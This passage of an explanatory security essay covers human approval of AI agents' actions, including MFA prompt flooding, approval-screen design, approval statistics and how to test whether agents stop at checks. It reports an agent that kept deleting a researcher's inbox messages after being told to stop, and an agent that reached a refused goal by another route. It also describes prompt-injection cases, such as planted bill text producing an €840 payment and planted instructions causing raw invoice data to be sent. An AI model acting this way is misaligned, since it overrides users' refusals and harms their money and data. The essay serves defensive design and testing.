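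This technique is called prompt flooding. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warns in *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* that an attacker who has a user's password can generate hundreds of requests in a short time.

Attackers who get a user's approval usually need only a few requests. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA?* analysed 15,000 attacks from June 2023 to May 2024 and found that users accepted 5%, mostly after receiving between one and five requests. Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, reports that about 1% of Microsoft's users accept a simple request on the first try. If each request independently had a 1% chance of being accepted, the chance that a user would accept at least one of five would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. An attacker with 1,000 stolen passwords could expect to get into about ten accounts by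 sending one request to each.

An agent makes these attacks harder to notice. Without one, a login request is suspicious if it arrives when the user isn't logging in to anything. If her agent works in the background, genuine requests will also arrive when she isn't logging in, and she may not know whether a request came from the agent or a thief.

Microsoft's remedy was number matching, in which the user types a number from the login page into her phone. Weinert reports that this eliminated flooding attacks in live tests when the phone also showed the app and the login's location. Microsoft then made number matching standard (ITPro, *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*). Typing the number seems to matter. In *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method* (Jubur, Saxena and Reegu, 2025), 65 people instead compared two codes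 and tapped "approve" if they matched, a method NIST no longer accepts. They approved more than 95% of genuine logins, but also about half of the fraudulent ones.

Number matching is weaker when the login page is in the agent's browser, because the user may have to get the number from the agent. A hijacked agent could open the user's bank login page and tell her the number is for the grocer. She can catch this only if her phone shows the bank's name and she reads it.

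### What the request should say

Even an approval request that names the right site may not describe what the agent will do there. Suppose a user asks her agent to pay an €84 water bill, but text planted in the emailed bill makes the agent prepare a payment of €840 to a stranger instead. Whether she can notice the change depends on who writes the approval request.

| Who writes the request | What she reads | What she can notice |
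|---|---|---|
| The bank, at login | "Approve login?" | Nothing about the payment |
| The agent | "Pay €84 to Northern Water" | Nothing, because the summary is false |
| The bank, from the payment it is about to make | "Pay €840 to J. Marsh. You have never paid this account before." | The wrong amount and the wrong payee |

In all three cases, the bank could receive a genuine fingerprint approval from the right person, but only the third approval shows that she had a chance to see the real payment. EU and UK rules already require banks to show the amount and payee for remote payments. Many other actions have no such rule.

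Users are unlikely to spot a false summary on their own. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong. Security warnings often made people trust the agent more, apparently because they took them as a sign of openness. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the user and take little effort to check.

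Asking several people to approve doesn't help if they all read the same false screen. On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025). Each transfer from the wallet needed at least three people to sign. According to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, the thieves had tampered with the web page where the signers reviewed transfers. The page showed a routine internal transfer, but the signatures gave the thieves control of the wallet. The signers also had a separate hardware device with a screen the thieves couldn't alter, but an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says they approved without checking the full details on it.

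An approval request can also mislead when its details are accurate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Planted instructions make the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The file name and recipient are correct, but the file contains the raw data that the user said not to send.

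Hossain and colleagues tested four designs on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in all. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Approved when unsafe | Approved when legitimate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
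| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The improvement in the last row could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each design. The volunteers also knew their job was to judge requests, so busy users might do worse. But the overall pattern is clear, and it gives a rough idea of how reliable an approval is. If one request in 100 is unsafe, about 0.6% of the requests people approve from a short description will be unsafe, compared with about 0.3% when the consequence is stated.

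The statement of the consequence has to come from software that records what the agent did, not from the agent's account. Hossain and colleagues built such a monitor, which detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A user relying on it would get no useful warning about the rest.

Refusing a request also has to be easy and effective. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests, perhaps partly because a plan arrives before the work starts, when it is easier to change. Refusing is easier when a shopping agent keeps the basket and offers to fix it than when it abandons the whole order. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes someone who refused several requests and then watched the agent continue by another approach. After a refusal, the agent should not try another way of reaching the same result until the user agrees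 to it.

### How many approvals to ask for

Suppose an agent takes 80 actions a week that affect a user's money, calendar or contacts. The user could approve every action, approve only those above a threshold, or set limits every four weeks and have the agent refuse anything outside them. The table excludes checks required by the sites.

| Action | Number per week | Approve every action | Approve above a threshold | Approve once in advance |
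|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar changes | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Messages to people she already writes to | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Messages to new people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Purchases up to €30 from familiar shops | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger purchases, or any from new shops | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Setting the limits | – | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Requests per week** | **80** | **80** | **7** | **0.25** |

In *DuoLungo*, Prapty and Tsudik (2026) studied 2,559 people at a university and found that approving a login on a phone takes nearly 8 seconds on average. At that speed, 80 requests a week would take about 11 minutes. At 33 seconds each, the time Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent, they would take 44 minutes, which few people would put up with. Seven requests at that slower speed would take about four minutes.

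A hijacked agent can get around a threshold based only on the size of each purchase by making ten purchases of €29, so the rule needs a limit on the weekly total as well. The rule should also cover actions that cost nothing but are hard to undo, such as deleting files, sharing private messages or changing a password.

Approving in advance produces the fewest requests, but people may still choose to be asked each time. One group in Yan's study set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They averaged 10.9 requests instead of 18. At that rate, the user in the table would still get about 48 a week.

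They were also less protected, blocking about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the people who approved everything individually. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that they had already been careful, but Yan's study doesn't establish the reason. The "never" rules stopped all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered, while people refused only 66 of the 199 they were asked about under "ask" rules. A user who is sure she never wants an agent to do something is better off saying so in advance than counting on refusing it later.

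An automated reviewer can remove many routine approval requests. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers saw. In Yan's study, a model reviewed actions for another group of participants and referred all seven unrequested ones to them, who approved 46% of those actions. Automated reviewers may therefore be better than people at spotting suspicious actions. But they can't show a bank that the customer wants the payment, so the bank still needs to ask her.

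For most users, the best compromise seems to be a threshold that produces about one approval request a day, with "never" rules for anything they are sure they don't want. Limits set in advance suit repetitive jobs such as a weekly grocery order, where the worst loss is small.

### Testing whether an agent stops

Even a good approval screen doesn't help if the agent acts without waiting for the answer. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. Developers should therefore test whether an agent stops at checks rather than trust the instruction to stop.

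1. Build imitation sites with CAPTCHAs, logins, one-time codes and payment approvals at known points in ordinary tasks.
2. Make it tempting to continue. Leave the code in a mailbox the agent can read, set a deadline, put the check late in a long task, or plant text claiming that the user has already agreed.
3. Have a tester approve some requests, refuse others and leave the rest unanswered.
4. Count how many checks the agent reached and how many it completed without approval. Also count how often it stopped needlessly, since an agent that never does anything would otherwise get a perfect score.

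The finished task may look fine even if the agent broke the rules, so someone has to read the logs. For each check, the logs should record what the user saw, what she answered and when, and what the agent then did. Violations could include acting before she approved, making a payment that differs from the one she approved, or finding another way to do something she refused. The records should come from the test site and from software the agent can't edit.

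Suppose the agent reaches 300 checks in independent trials and never completes one without approval. Its true violation rate, *p*, may still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same answer. One violation in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

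If the agent then encounters a million checks, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 completed without approval. The real number could be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. A developer would need about three million clean trials to bring the bound down to one in a million.

Repeating the same trial adds less information than running a new one. Anthropic reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in Claude Code's automated mode. The outside testers used 72 scenarios, ten times each. The upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but about 4% if each scenario always gave the same result, because there would effectively be only 72 trials.

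The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the test. Attackers will write new text, and if a popular site redesigns its login page, an agent could start failing there on every visit. A developer should keep checking after release by reading a random sample of logs, with users' permission. If 3,000 sampled checks contain no violations, the bound falls to about 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 violations in a million checks. For checks that protect money or accounts, the developer should also make sure the agent can't read the code, and the bank should refuse any payment without a matching approval.
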